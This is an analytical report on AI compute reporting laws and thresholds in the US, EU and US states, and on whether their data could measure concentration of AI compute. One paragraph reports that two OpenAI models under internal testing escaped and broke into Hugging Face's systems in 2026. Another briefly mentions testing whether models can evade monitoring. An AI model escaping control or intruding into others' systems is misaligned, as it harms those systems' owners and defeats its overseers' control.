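# Mandatory Reporting of AI Compute and Training Runs as Evidence of Concentration

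## What is reported, and what a measure of concentration needs

Under mandatory compute reporting, AI companies must by law tell a public authority how much computing they used to build a model, or how much computing hardware they hold. The United States introduced such a requirement by executive order in 2023 and dropped it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act includes one, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to companies whose training runs exceed a certain size. Governments wrote these rules mainly to keep track of dangerous capabilities. The same figures might also show how few organisations control the computing behind the most capable AI systems. Whether they can depends on what companies must report and what data are needed to measure concentration.

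### Computing work and computing capacity

"Compute" means computing work, or the capacity to do it. The basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A model learns from data during a training run, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes as the most compute-intensive part of AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

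Those numbers are totals, whereas capacity is a maximum rate, measured in FLOP per second. It describes a cluster, which is a set of AI chips connected by fast networking so that they can work on one task. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the largest known cluster in March 2025 was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips and a peak capacity of about 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second.

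Training compute is capacity multiplied by time and by the fraction of peak performance the chips achieve. Pilz and colleagues assume a fraction of 40%. At that rate, Colossus would perform about 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second and match GPT-4's training compute in about three days. A cluster one-thirtieth the size would need about three months. The total is the same in both cases, so a regulator who receives only the total learns little about how much hardware the company has.

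In economic terms, capacity is a stock, which a company holds at a given date, while a training run or a chip purchase is a flow, which happens over a period. The two can give quite different pictures of the same company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, meaning running finished models for users. The group had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research-and-development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A complete register of finished training runs would therefore leave out most of the work OpenAI's chips do.

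Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of advanced AI chips. Whoever kept the registry could add up the transfers to work out how many chips each buyer had accumulated. The registry would not show what the buyer did with the chips or who rented them.

### Why the distribution matters

Compute is easier to count than the other ingredients of AI. Chips are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, and two companies cannot run different jobs on the same chip at once, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. So people who worry about concentrated power tend to look at chips first.

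Part of the worry is economic. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which access to compute leads to better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for the next round of infrastructure. Firms that can reserve scarce capacity years ahead benefit most. Academic groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about their largest systems, even where no law prevents it.

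The political version goes further. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could let a small group do what once took a large workforce, so the group would no longer need to persuade that workforce. A developer that automated AI research before its rivals might get further and further ahead of them. Governments that drew most of their revenue from AI companies would have less incentive to look after citizens. Hadshar also says this might not happen, because competition might stay fierce, the number of frontier companies might grow, or a runaway lead might shrink before it became decisive.

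*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that whether a lead in compute gives a lasting advantage depends on which kind of performance turns out to be valuable. On measures the paper calls "meek", a developer that outspends everyone gets only a temporary advantage, because better hardware and algorithms soon let smaller competitors catch up. On measures where performance keeps rising without limit, a developer that can keep increasing its spending exponentially can retain capabilities that others cannot reach. A concentration figure cannot show which kind of performance matters commercially. Figures from several years would at least show whether the lead in hardware was eroding, which a single figure could not.

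### What companies volunteer and what outsiders can estimate

The best public evidence that ownership has shifted is the dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues assembled from company announcements, existing lists and web searches. Companies' share of the total performance in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The largest known publicly owned machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

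The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. That is probably enough to show the broad shift from public to private ownership. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing systems are more likely to be private, and the true shift may be larger. The data are far too incomplete to compare individual companies. Pilz and colleagues captured about half of Meta's supercomputer performance and none of Apple's, and they decline to make such comparisons for that reason. The dataset therefore establishes that the private sector holds most of this hardware, but not how it is divided among companies.

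Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap. The Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, relies on owners to submit their machines. Cloud companies have little reason to take a valuable system away from paying work to run the ranking's test, and Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022. The test also measures high-precision arithmetic that AI training hardly uses. Companies that advertise their clusters are often vague about how many they have, to avoid informing competitors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of major AI developers, also found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque.

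Outside estimators have still got surprisingly far. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It uses chip vendors' earnings, analysts' research and press reports to estimate how many chips there are and who owns them. The method works tolerably well for the largest buyers but is less reliable for a laboratory inside a larger company. For Google DeepMind in December 2025, Epoch AI gives a 90% range from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on one widely used Nvidia chip). OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory that has disclosed its own capacity over time.

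Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the total extent of their infrastructure. They are mainly concerned that officials lack data on their own country's computing. The reports would also supply much of the data that a measure of concentration lacks, if the figures, or totals derived from them, reached someone outside the government. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator holding every company's numbers would be an unusually attractive target for commercial and state espionage.

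### What a concentration figure requires

A usable measure of concentration requires five things: who controls the compute, how much they control, the date, the total being divided, and a method of counting that is the same for everyone. An error in any of these can change the ranking of companies, sometimes drastically.

A ranking of companies by compute depends on whether control means owning chips or using them. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use, hardly figure in a ranking of owners. In a ranking of users, they come first and third by Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025. A cloud owner can decide whom to serve when a contract ends, while the tenant decides what to train until then, so someone worried about political power might reasonably care about both. Joint ventures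 make control harder to assign, as do companies that both supply compute and use it themselves. SpaceX, for example, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which are also its competitors.

Comparing amounts of compute requires a common unit, and the choice of unit affects the result. Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak rate of 8-bit (low-precision) operations with that of Nvidia's H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. Electrical power is easier to verify from outside but doesn't reflect improvements in the chips. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year in 2024 and 2025 when measured in gigawatts, and by Epoch AI's estimate quadrupled when measured in computing power. The private share of computing power in the data of Pilz and colleagues rises from about 80% to about 85% if each machine is counted at its best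 performance across several levels of precision.

With growth this fast, dates matter more than in most industries. If two equal companies each grow fourfold a year and one reports three months after the other, the one that reports later will look about 1.4 times as large. Delivery dates are also misleading, because chip vendors record revenue when they hand hardware to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the chips may not be running in a data centre until weeks or months later.

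Calculating a developer's share also requires a suitable total to divide by. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022. That total covers every tracked AI chip, including those that rank advertisements and videos, and Epoch AI has argued separately that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A developer with a modest share of the world's AI chips can therefore have a large share of frontier training. Mandatory reporting that applies only above a threshold also omits everyone below it, so the reports add up to less than the true total by an unknown amount.

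Common counting rules may be the hardest requirement to meet. When Casper, Bailey and Schreier wrote *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), they knew of only two open sets of guidelines, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a draft from the European Commission. The two differ on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The Commission's draft counts the teacher's training, while the industry guideline allows a developer to leave it out. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the cost of training the stronger model that helped to teach it. If companies follow different rules, their figures cannot be added together. Casper and colleagues propose that each developer provide an itemised, auditable account, with reasons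 for every estimate and exclusion.

Once the five are in place, the calculation is simple. A company's share is its compute divided by the total, and the top-firm share is the largest of these. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all holders' percentage shares. It ranges from near 0 for many small holders to 10,000 for a single one. If four companies hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the total, the top-firm share is 40% and the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If six companies with 10% each hold the rest instead, the top-firm share stays at 40% but the HHI falls to 2,200.

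### The reporting regimes

Belfield sorted the duties on AI companies in 2024 into four groups: giving notice of a frontier training run, describing security measures, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. Only the data centre reports concern a stock of compute. Of the AI-specific rules in the table below, only the US federal ones required companies to report the capacity of their clusters. The order behind those rules was in effect only from October 2023 to January 2025 (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). The European Commission's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report of the same name. The last two rows of the table are general disclosure laws, which reveal compute only indirectly.

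| Place | Legal basis | Date | Status in December 2026 | What companies report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Large training runs, large clusters, safety test results |
| United States | BIS proposal for quarterly reports | September 2024 | Never made final | Large training runs and clusters |
| European Union | AI Act | 2024 | In force for general-purpose models | Models above a compute threshold, with technical documentation |
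| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | September 2025 | In force | Safety frameworks, model reports, serious incidents |
| New York | RAISE Act | December 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety frameworks, serious incidents |
| Illinois | State law on frontier developers | 2026 | Enacted | Safety frameworks, serious incidents |
| European Union | Energy Efficiency Directive | 2023 | In force | Energy use of data centres |
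| United States | Federal securities laws | 1933 and 1934 | In force | Spending and purchase commitments of listed companies |

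## How a threshold decides who must report

Most of the AI-specific laws apply once a training run passes a fixed number of operations, which is 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in the US federal rules and the state laws. The federal rules also had a hardware threshold of 10^20 operations per second. A company near a threshold has to estimate its compute before it knows whether the law applies, and two engineers working in good faith could disagree about whether the same project exceeds it.

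### Estimating a training run

For a language model the usual estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more.

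Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text, close to the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU threshold and a bit over a third of the US one. With the same number of parameters, the developer could use up to about 42 trillion tokens before reaching the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

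Someone who counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single operation would get half the total. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that ran the federal survey, noted in its 2024 proposal that the pair counts as two (Federal Register, 2024). Using the wrong parameter count can cause a much larger error. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token, and only the parameters in use count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are used on any one token, would take 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. An outsider who used the full trillion would get 9 × 10^25, which is twenty times the correct figure and would wrongly place the model above the EU line.

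The formula assumes six operations per parameter per token, which doesn't fit reinforcement learning well. The model generates many attempts at a problem and is rewarded for the good ones, so much of the computation goes into generating text, which takes only two operations per parameter per token. A developer can calculate the total from its hardware records instead, but outsiders rarely have those.

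### Converting the cluster line into chips

The 2023 executive order applied to a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and networking of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). It included the networking condition because chips that share a training run constantly exchange results, so slowly connected servers could not train one large model efficiently. BIS's proposal kept the 10^20 figure and raised the networking figure to 300 Gbit/s. It also dropped the single-data-centre requirement and covered any machines "transitively connected" at that speed. If A has a fast link to B, and B to C, all three belong to one cluster, so neighbouring buildings with fast enough links would have counted together.

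It takes about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips to reach a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, because the standard server version has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision the H100 is twice as fast, so half as many are needed. Even fewer of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are needed.

| Chip and precision | Peak operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 |
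|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 9.89 × 10^14 | 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | 44,400 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | 22,200 |

The proposal specified peak performance "without sparsity". This excludes the doubled figures that Nvidia also advertises, which assume that the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. But the proposal did not specify a numerical precision. A company with 70,000 H100s would be below the threshold if it counted operations at 16 bits and above it at 8. The phrase "theoretical maximum" probably favours the 8-bit reading, since some developers do train at 8 bits, though BIS never had to decide. The gap between the two counts is wider on newer hardware. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster at 8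 bits than at 16.

The cluster threshold is consistent with the training threshold. A cluster at exactly 10^20, running at 40% of its peak, performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A developer that used a quarter as many chips for just under four months would have had to report the training run but not the cluster. The hardware test also has a gap that matters more for measuring concentration. A company with five separate clusters of 90,000 H100s each would have 450,000 chips and, on the 16-bit reading, nothing to report under that test.

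The hardware test would plainly have required a cloud company to report a large cluster it built, but it is unclear whether a tenant such as OpenAI or Anthropic, renting the whole cluster for three years, would also have had to report it. The proposal covered anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" such a cluster, but did not define possession.

### What goes into the total

A model goes through several stages of training, and the laws differ on which stages to add together. BIS proposed defining a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example, so fine-tuning counts. But BIS did not state that a developer must add the stages together. If each stage is a separate run, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations initially and 5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning stays below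 the 10^26 threshold, even though its training took 1.3 × 10^26 operations in total.

California's law removes that doubt by counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It does not mention synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. A recital in the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, includes synthetic data generation in the cumulative total, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. The same model can therefore have a larger official total under the EU's law than under California's, and the difference could be big for a developer that trains small models on the output of a large one.

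None of the three definitions adds together the compute from a company's abandoned runs and small experiments. A single experiment may count as a run under the BIS wording, but it would almost never be large enough to reach the reporting threshold. So every total leaves out the experiments that, by Epoch AI's estimate, account for most of OpenAI's research compute.

Companies that modify someone else's model need a separate rule. Without one, a hobbyist who spent a few hundred dollars adjusting a large open model would have to count all the compute used to train it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter example, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out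 the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, a company that doesn't know the original figure therefore faces a stricter test. Because developers have become secretive about training compute, this fallback may well be the rule companies use in practice.

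In California, by contrast, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model, so modest fine-tuning of another company's giant model doesn't count. For fine-tuned models, the state's vetoed 2024 bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have combined a compute threshold, which a state agency would eventually set, with a cost above $10 million at average cloud prices.

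Under a cost test, unlike a compute test, the effective compute threshold rises as computing gets cheaper. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and achieves 40% of its 16-bit peak, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the rental price halves, the same amount buys twice as much compute. The bill would also have raised the dollar figure each year with inflation.

### The revenue test

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that US bills often pair a high compute threshold, modeled on the 2023 order, with a test of cost or revenue. The state laws use revenue. A frontier developer counts as "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised this figure from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, and in the same round of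 changes they excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

Because affiliates' revenue counts, a laboratory inside a large company passes the threshold easily, as Google DeepMind does through its parent's advertising revenue. A new company funded by investors may not pass. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 70 million H100-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Several start-ups have raised more than that before earning much revenue. A start-up that carried out such a run would be a frontier developer but not a large one, and the missing details would concern the newcomers whose arrival makes the field less concentrated.

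A company that passes both tests is covered by the law but may not have to report on a particular model. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two models under internal testing at OpenAI escaped in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No disclosure duty under California's law applied. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. The federal proposal would have applied earlier in a model's life, requiring companies to give notice of training runs and clusters they planned within the next six months.

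### Frontier models below the line

When BIS published its proposal, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. It said that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold of 10^26 operations. Future frontier models were expected to reach it.

That has happened only in part. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Many took considerably less. These totals include reinforcement learning and other later training, according to the opening post of the forum thread, which cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. Kaplan also says that public estimates of the models' compute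 have typically been too high.

Kaplan gives two reasons why capability no longer follows training compute closely. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, and reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model after its initial training. The evidence for the second reason comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. The comparison between companies is rough because they measure loss on different text.

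These scores are stronger evidence against regulating by loss than against regulating by compute. Reinforcement learning uses operations too, and under a law that counts them, the total would rise from one Sonnet to the next. The statement about 10^26 is the relevant evidence on the thresholds, but Anthropic gave no figure for each model, and "most" allows the largest ones to be exceptions. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did as well. This is an outsider's guess, and Nesov's earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 for the initial training of the Opus 4 series now looks several times too high.

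If Nesov is right about the big models, each reporting trigger has a different effect. The federal rule for training runs, had it survived, would have produced notices about only a few Anthropic models. The state laws apply to the developer, so a single run above 10^26 is enough to cover Anthropic, and it stays covered even if its later models use less compute. Reports about individual models are less certain, because California defines a frontier model by its own compute. A Claude model below the threshold is exempt from the duties that attach to frontier models, however capable it is. A company that reached the frontier of capability using only models below 10^26 would never count as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

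The EU threshold is ten times lower, so more models could exceed it. Kaplan's disclosure is compatible with every Claude model of 2026 being above 10^25, but doesn't establish that. The EU also counts compute more broadly, so if Anthropic trained some of its smaller models on text from its larger ones, the official EU total might be well above the number the company has in mind.

The hardware test would have held up best. Better algorithms let a developer do more with a cluster but don't make the cluster smaller, and Anthropic's overall compute is growing fast. Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $10 billion would buy about 7 × 10^27 operations,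 seventy times the US training threshold. Anthropic's real prices and chips are different, and much of the money pays for serving customers. Even so, a company can be one of the world's largest users of AI compute while most of its releases stay under the threshold.

### Keeping, lowering or replacing the line

A compute threshold is practical because a company can apply it before training begins. The company knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, but it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The amount of compute also doesn't depend on how well examiners designed a test or whether the model performed below its ability. The threshold exempts nearly everyone from reporting, and a university group or small firm can usually tell easily that it is nowhere near 10^26 operations.

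Critics reply that the threshold no longer identifies dangerous models, which is the purpose of most of these laws. One critic, who started the forum thread, calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because a project too small for monitors to notice might now train a very capable model. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a copy would still take 10^26. That is somewhat reassuring in 2026, but any further gain in efficiency would put the copy below the threshold.

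A safety regulator uses compute as a proxy for danger and has reason to drop it when the proxy fails, but a concentration measure counts compute itself. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. For measuring concentration, the law's defect is that it applies to each run separately. A threshold on all the compute a company uses in a year would easily catch Anthropic, however it divided its work into runs. It would also catch firms that use their chips to rank videos, so companies would have to report what they used the chips for.

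Lowering the US threshold to 10^25 operations would bring back many of the missing models, but it would also cover many others. At the prices used above, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a moderately funded start-up could afford, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level by June 2025. The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk, but lets its provider argue otherwise. The 2023 US order set one lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, where much smaller models might be dangerous.

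Proposals to replace compute as the threshold mostly come from people focused on safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan, of Anthropic, objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and that a limit on loss would push developers to do more reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much of the development work AI is doing, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories. Anthropic has a stake in the design because it would be subject to any such scheme, but the published scores support the objection to loss. None of these measures would reveal how much hardware a company controls. A regulator could sensibly use capability to decide which models to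 examine and still require companies to report compute.

Someone needs the power to change a reporting threshold. The 2023 order gave that power to the Commerce Department, and BIS made limited use of it, changing the networking figure but keeping the 10^26 threshold. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. It can also designate an individual model below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of business users. This second power suits the problem Kaplan describes, because officials can cover one unusually capable model without covering every other model of its size.

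California chose a slower method. An early version of its bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but legislators removed that provision, according to another California Assembly analysis. The law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and leaves the decision to the Legislature. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, still treats the choice of which companies to cover as an open design question. Eight days after it appeared, the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the Legislature took "all" literally, the compute threshold would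 no longer decide who must meet those standards. More likely, it would need a new definition of an AI company, and legislators would again have to choose a numerical threshold.

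## The US federal reporting of 2023 to 2025

The US federal government came closer than the European Union or any US state to keeping a register of large AI clusters. President Biden ordered the reporting in October 2023, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran one compulsory survey and drafted a permanent rule. President Trump revoked the order before BIS finalized the rule. The public never saw the survey data, but the draft rule is still available and shows how hard it is to get a usable count of clusters from a notification requirement.

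### The two duties in the order

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two duties. One applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". The term meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. These companies had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it from interference. They also had to report who owned and who possessed the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy), how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

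The other duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Covering possession matters for measuring concentration because it includes clusters that were already running, even those of companies that built no models. If every holder had reported, BIS could have added up the capacity of all clusters above the threshold and worked out each holder's share.

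The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government organise industry for national defence. Under the Act, the president can demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including to study whether American industry can support national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated that power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS. BIS was already using the power to survey other industries about production, supply chains, employment and research.

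BIS explained why AI belonged among them when it published its proposed rule in the Federal Register in September 2024. Makers of military aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment already use AI models, and more capable models could improve their products. The defence industry therefore needs access to capable, reliable models. To judge whether it will have that access, the government must know how many companies are building such models or own the hardware to build them. It could then decide whether to stimulate development, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini took as a hint of possible government funding. This reasoning is close to a concern about concentration, but BIS was asking whether the country had enough suppliers, not whether a few had too much power.

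### The survey of January 2024

BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The White House announced that month that the Commerce Department had begun requiring reports on the most powerful models and large clusters. A legal memo on Mondaq infers that the announcement referred to this survey. The trade publication MeriTalk calls the survey a pilot.

Little is publicly known about which companies answered. BIS said only that the recipients were companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. It did not name them or say how many there were. BIS evidently looked for model developers, so a company that owned a huge cluster and rented it all out may never have received the questions, even though the order covered it.

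The closest thing to a published result is BIS's estimate, eight months later, that zero to 15 companies were above its thresholds. That range is oddly wide, since BIS had by then received answers that companies were required to give. Perhaps BIS kept it vague to protect confidential answers, or perhaps companies' plans did not make clear which of them would cross the thresholds. Either way, the range is too wide to measure concentration, because the HHI would be about 670 with 15 equal holders and 10,000 with one.

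### How the quarterly reports would have worked

The proposed rule would have turned the survey into a permanent system. Companies that had or planned a training run or cluster above the thresholds would have emailed BIS a notice every quarter, by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each notice would have had to list the activities planned for the following six months. A company that meant to switch on a large cluster in September 2025 would have told BIS by 15 April.

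BIS would then have sent questions, though the draft set no deadline for sending them. The company would have had 30 calendar days to answer them all. If BIS found the notice or the answers incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to send a corrected version, and another 14 if that was incomplete too. It would have had seven days to respond to a request for clarification, though it could have asked for more time.

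A company with no further large projects had to affirm each quarter, for seven quarters after its last notice, that it had nothing to report. It could then stop until it planned another large project. If the company in the example gave its last notice in July 2025, it would have sent its seventh affirmation in April 2027. After that it would no longer have appeared in BIS's quarterly records, even if its cluster was still running at full capacity.

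BIS estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, about the work of two and a half full-time employees. If 15 companies had to report, each would have spent about 330 hours a year on it.

### Counting clusters from the notices

The order required anyone who possessed a large cluster to report it, but the draft rule covered only those acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" one. A company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect, and was not building another, would not have had to report it.

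This could badly distort a measure of concentration. Suppose three companies each have one cluster of 150,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and two of them finished theirs before the rule began. Each company holds a third of the total, so the HHI is about 3,300. An analyst with only the new notices would see one company holding everything and would calculate an HHI of 10,000.

BIS had a partial remedy for companies that had answered the survey. According to the explanatory text at the front of the proposal, they could send only additions, updates and changes to what they had already reported, so the survey would have served as a starting record. BIS would have had no such record for a company that the survey missed, unless it asked for one. The explanatory text also mentions companies that "possess" clusters, so officials may well have meant to cover existing clusters, but the draft rule that companies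 would have had to obey does not cover them.

Even with a complete opening balance, the running total would have become inaccurate over time because the draft did not require companies to report selling or closing a cluster. If one company sold a cluster to another, the buyer would have reported acquiring it while the seller reported nothing, and the same chips would have been counted twice.

The six-month window causes another kind of double counting, because notices were due every three months. The cluster planned for September 2025 belonged in both the April and July notices, and in the October notice too if construction slipped to December. BIS did not ask companies to give each project a permanent identifier, so someone adding up the notices could easily have counted one cluster three times.

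BIS's follow-up questions might have cleared up much of this, but the draft did not require the right ones. It listed four topics: training activities and their protection, possession of model weights, red-team results, and other information on safety, reliability or national security risks. The first three come from the order's duty on model developers, and the fourth is a catch-all. The list omitted each cluster's location and total computing power, which the order names explicitly. BIS could still have asked for them, since the list was not exhaustive. But it planned to send questions and instructions to each company after receiving a notice, and the draft did not guarantee that every holder would get the same question in the same units. The resulting figures may be enough for an official to understand one company but be impossible to add up across companies.

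The notices on training runs had a similar weakness. A company had to tell BIS that a run exceeded the threshold, but not by how much, so a run just over the threshold could have produced the same notice as a run 50 times larger.

BIS could have fixed most of the hardware reporting by also requiring each holder to list all its large clusters on a fixed date every quarter, with an identifier, location and capacity for each. The order already gave BIS the authority to ask for this information.

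### Who had to report

The rule applied to any "covered U.S. person", which included US citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Universities and research centres counted as companies.

So a Californian company that ran a data centre in Norway through a branch would have had to report it. It is less clear whether the company would have had to report a data centre run by a Norwegian subsidiary, because the subsidiary is formed under Norwegian law. A foreign company that directly owned a cluster in Texas seems to have been outside the rule, since the clause on people located in the United States covers only individuals. But many foreign companies operate through an American subsidiary, which would have been covered.

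The resulting total would have measured the compute held by American persons, which differs from both the world's compute and the compute on American soil. It would have left out most Chinese and European developers, so each American company's share of the reported total would have been larger than its share of the world's compute.

### Foreign customers of American clouds

A separate part of the order required the Commerce Department to propose that US cloud providers report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until the department wrote its own definition, this covered any model that exceeded the training threshold and was trained on a cluster that met the hardware threshold. Providers would have had to report at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud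 services would have had to send the same details to the provider, which would have passed them to the government.

This duty was based instead on the president's emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks, as Biden explained in a message to Congress printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*. The Commerce Department published its proposal in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order.

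Cloud reports would have identified who was using a rented cluster, which the BIS draft left vague, but only when the tenant was foreign. BIS would have learned, for example, which foreign laboratory was training a large model on Amazon's machines. Anthropic, an American company that also rents from Amazon, would have had to report its own large training runs, but no rule clearly required anyone to report whose chips Anthropic used. Cloud reports also didn't have to include the number of chips or the length of the lease, so even the foreign tenants' shares of compute would have been unknown.

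### Objections to the federal scheme

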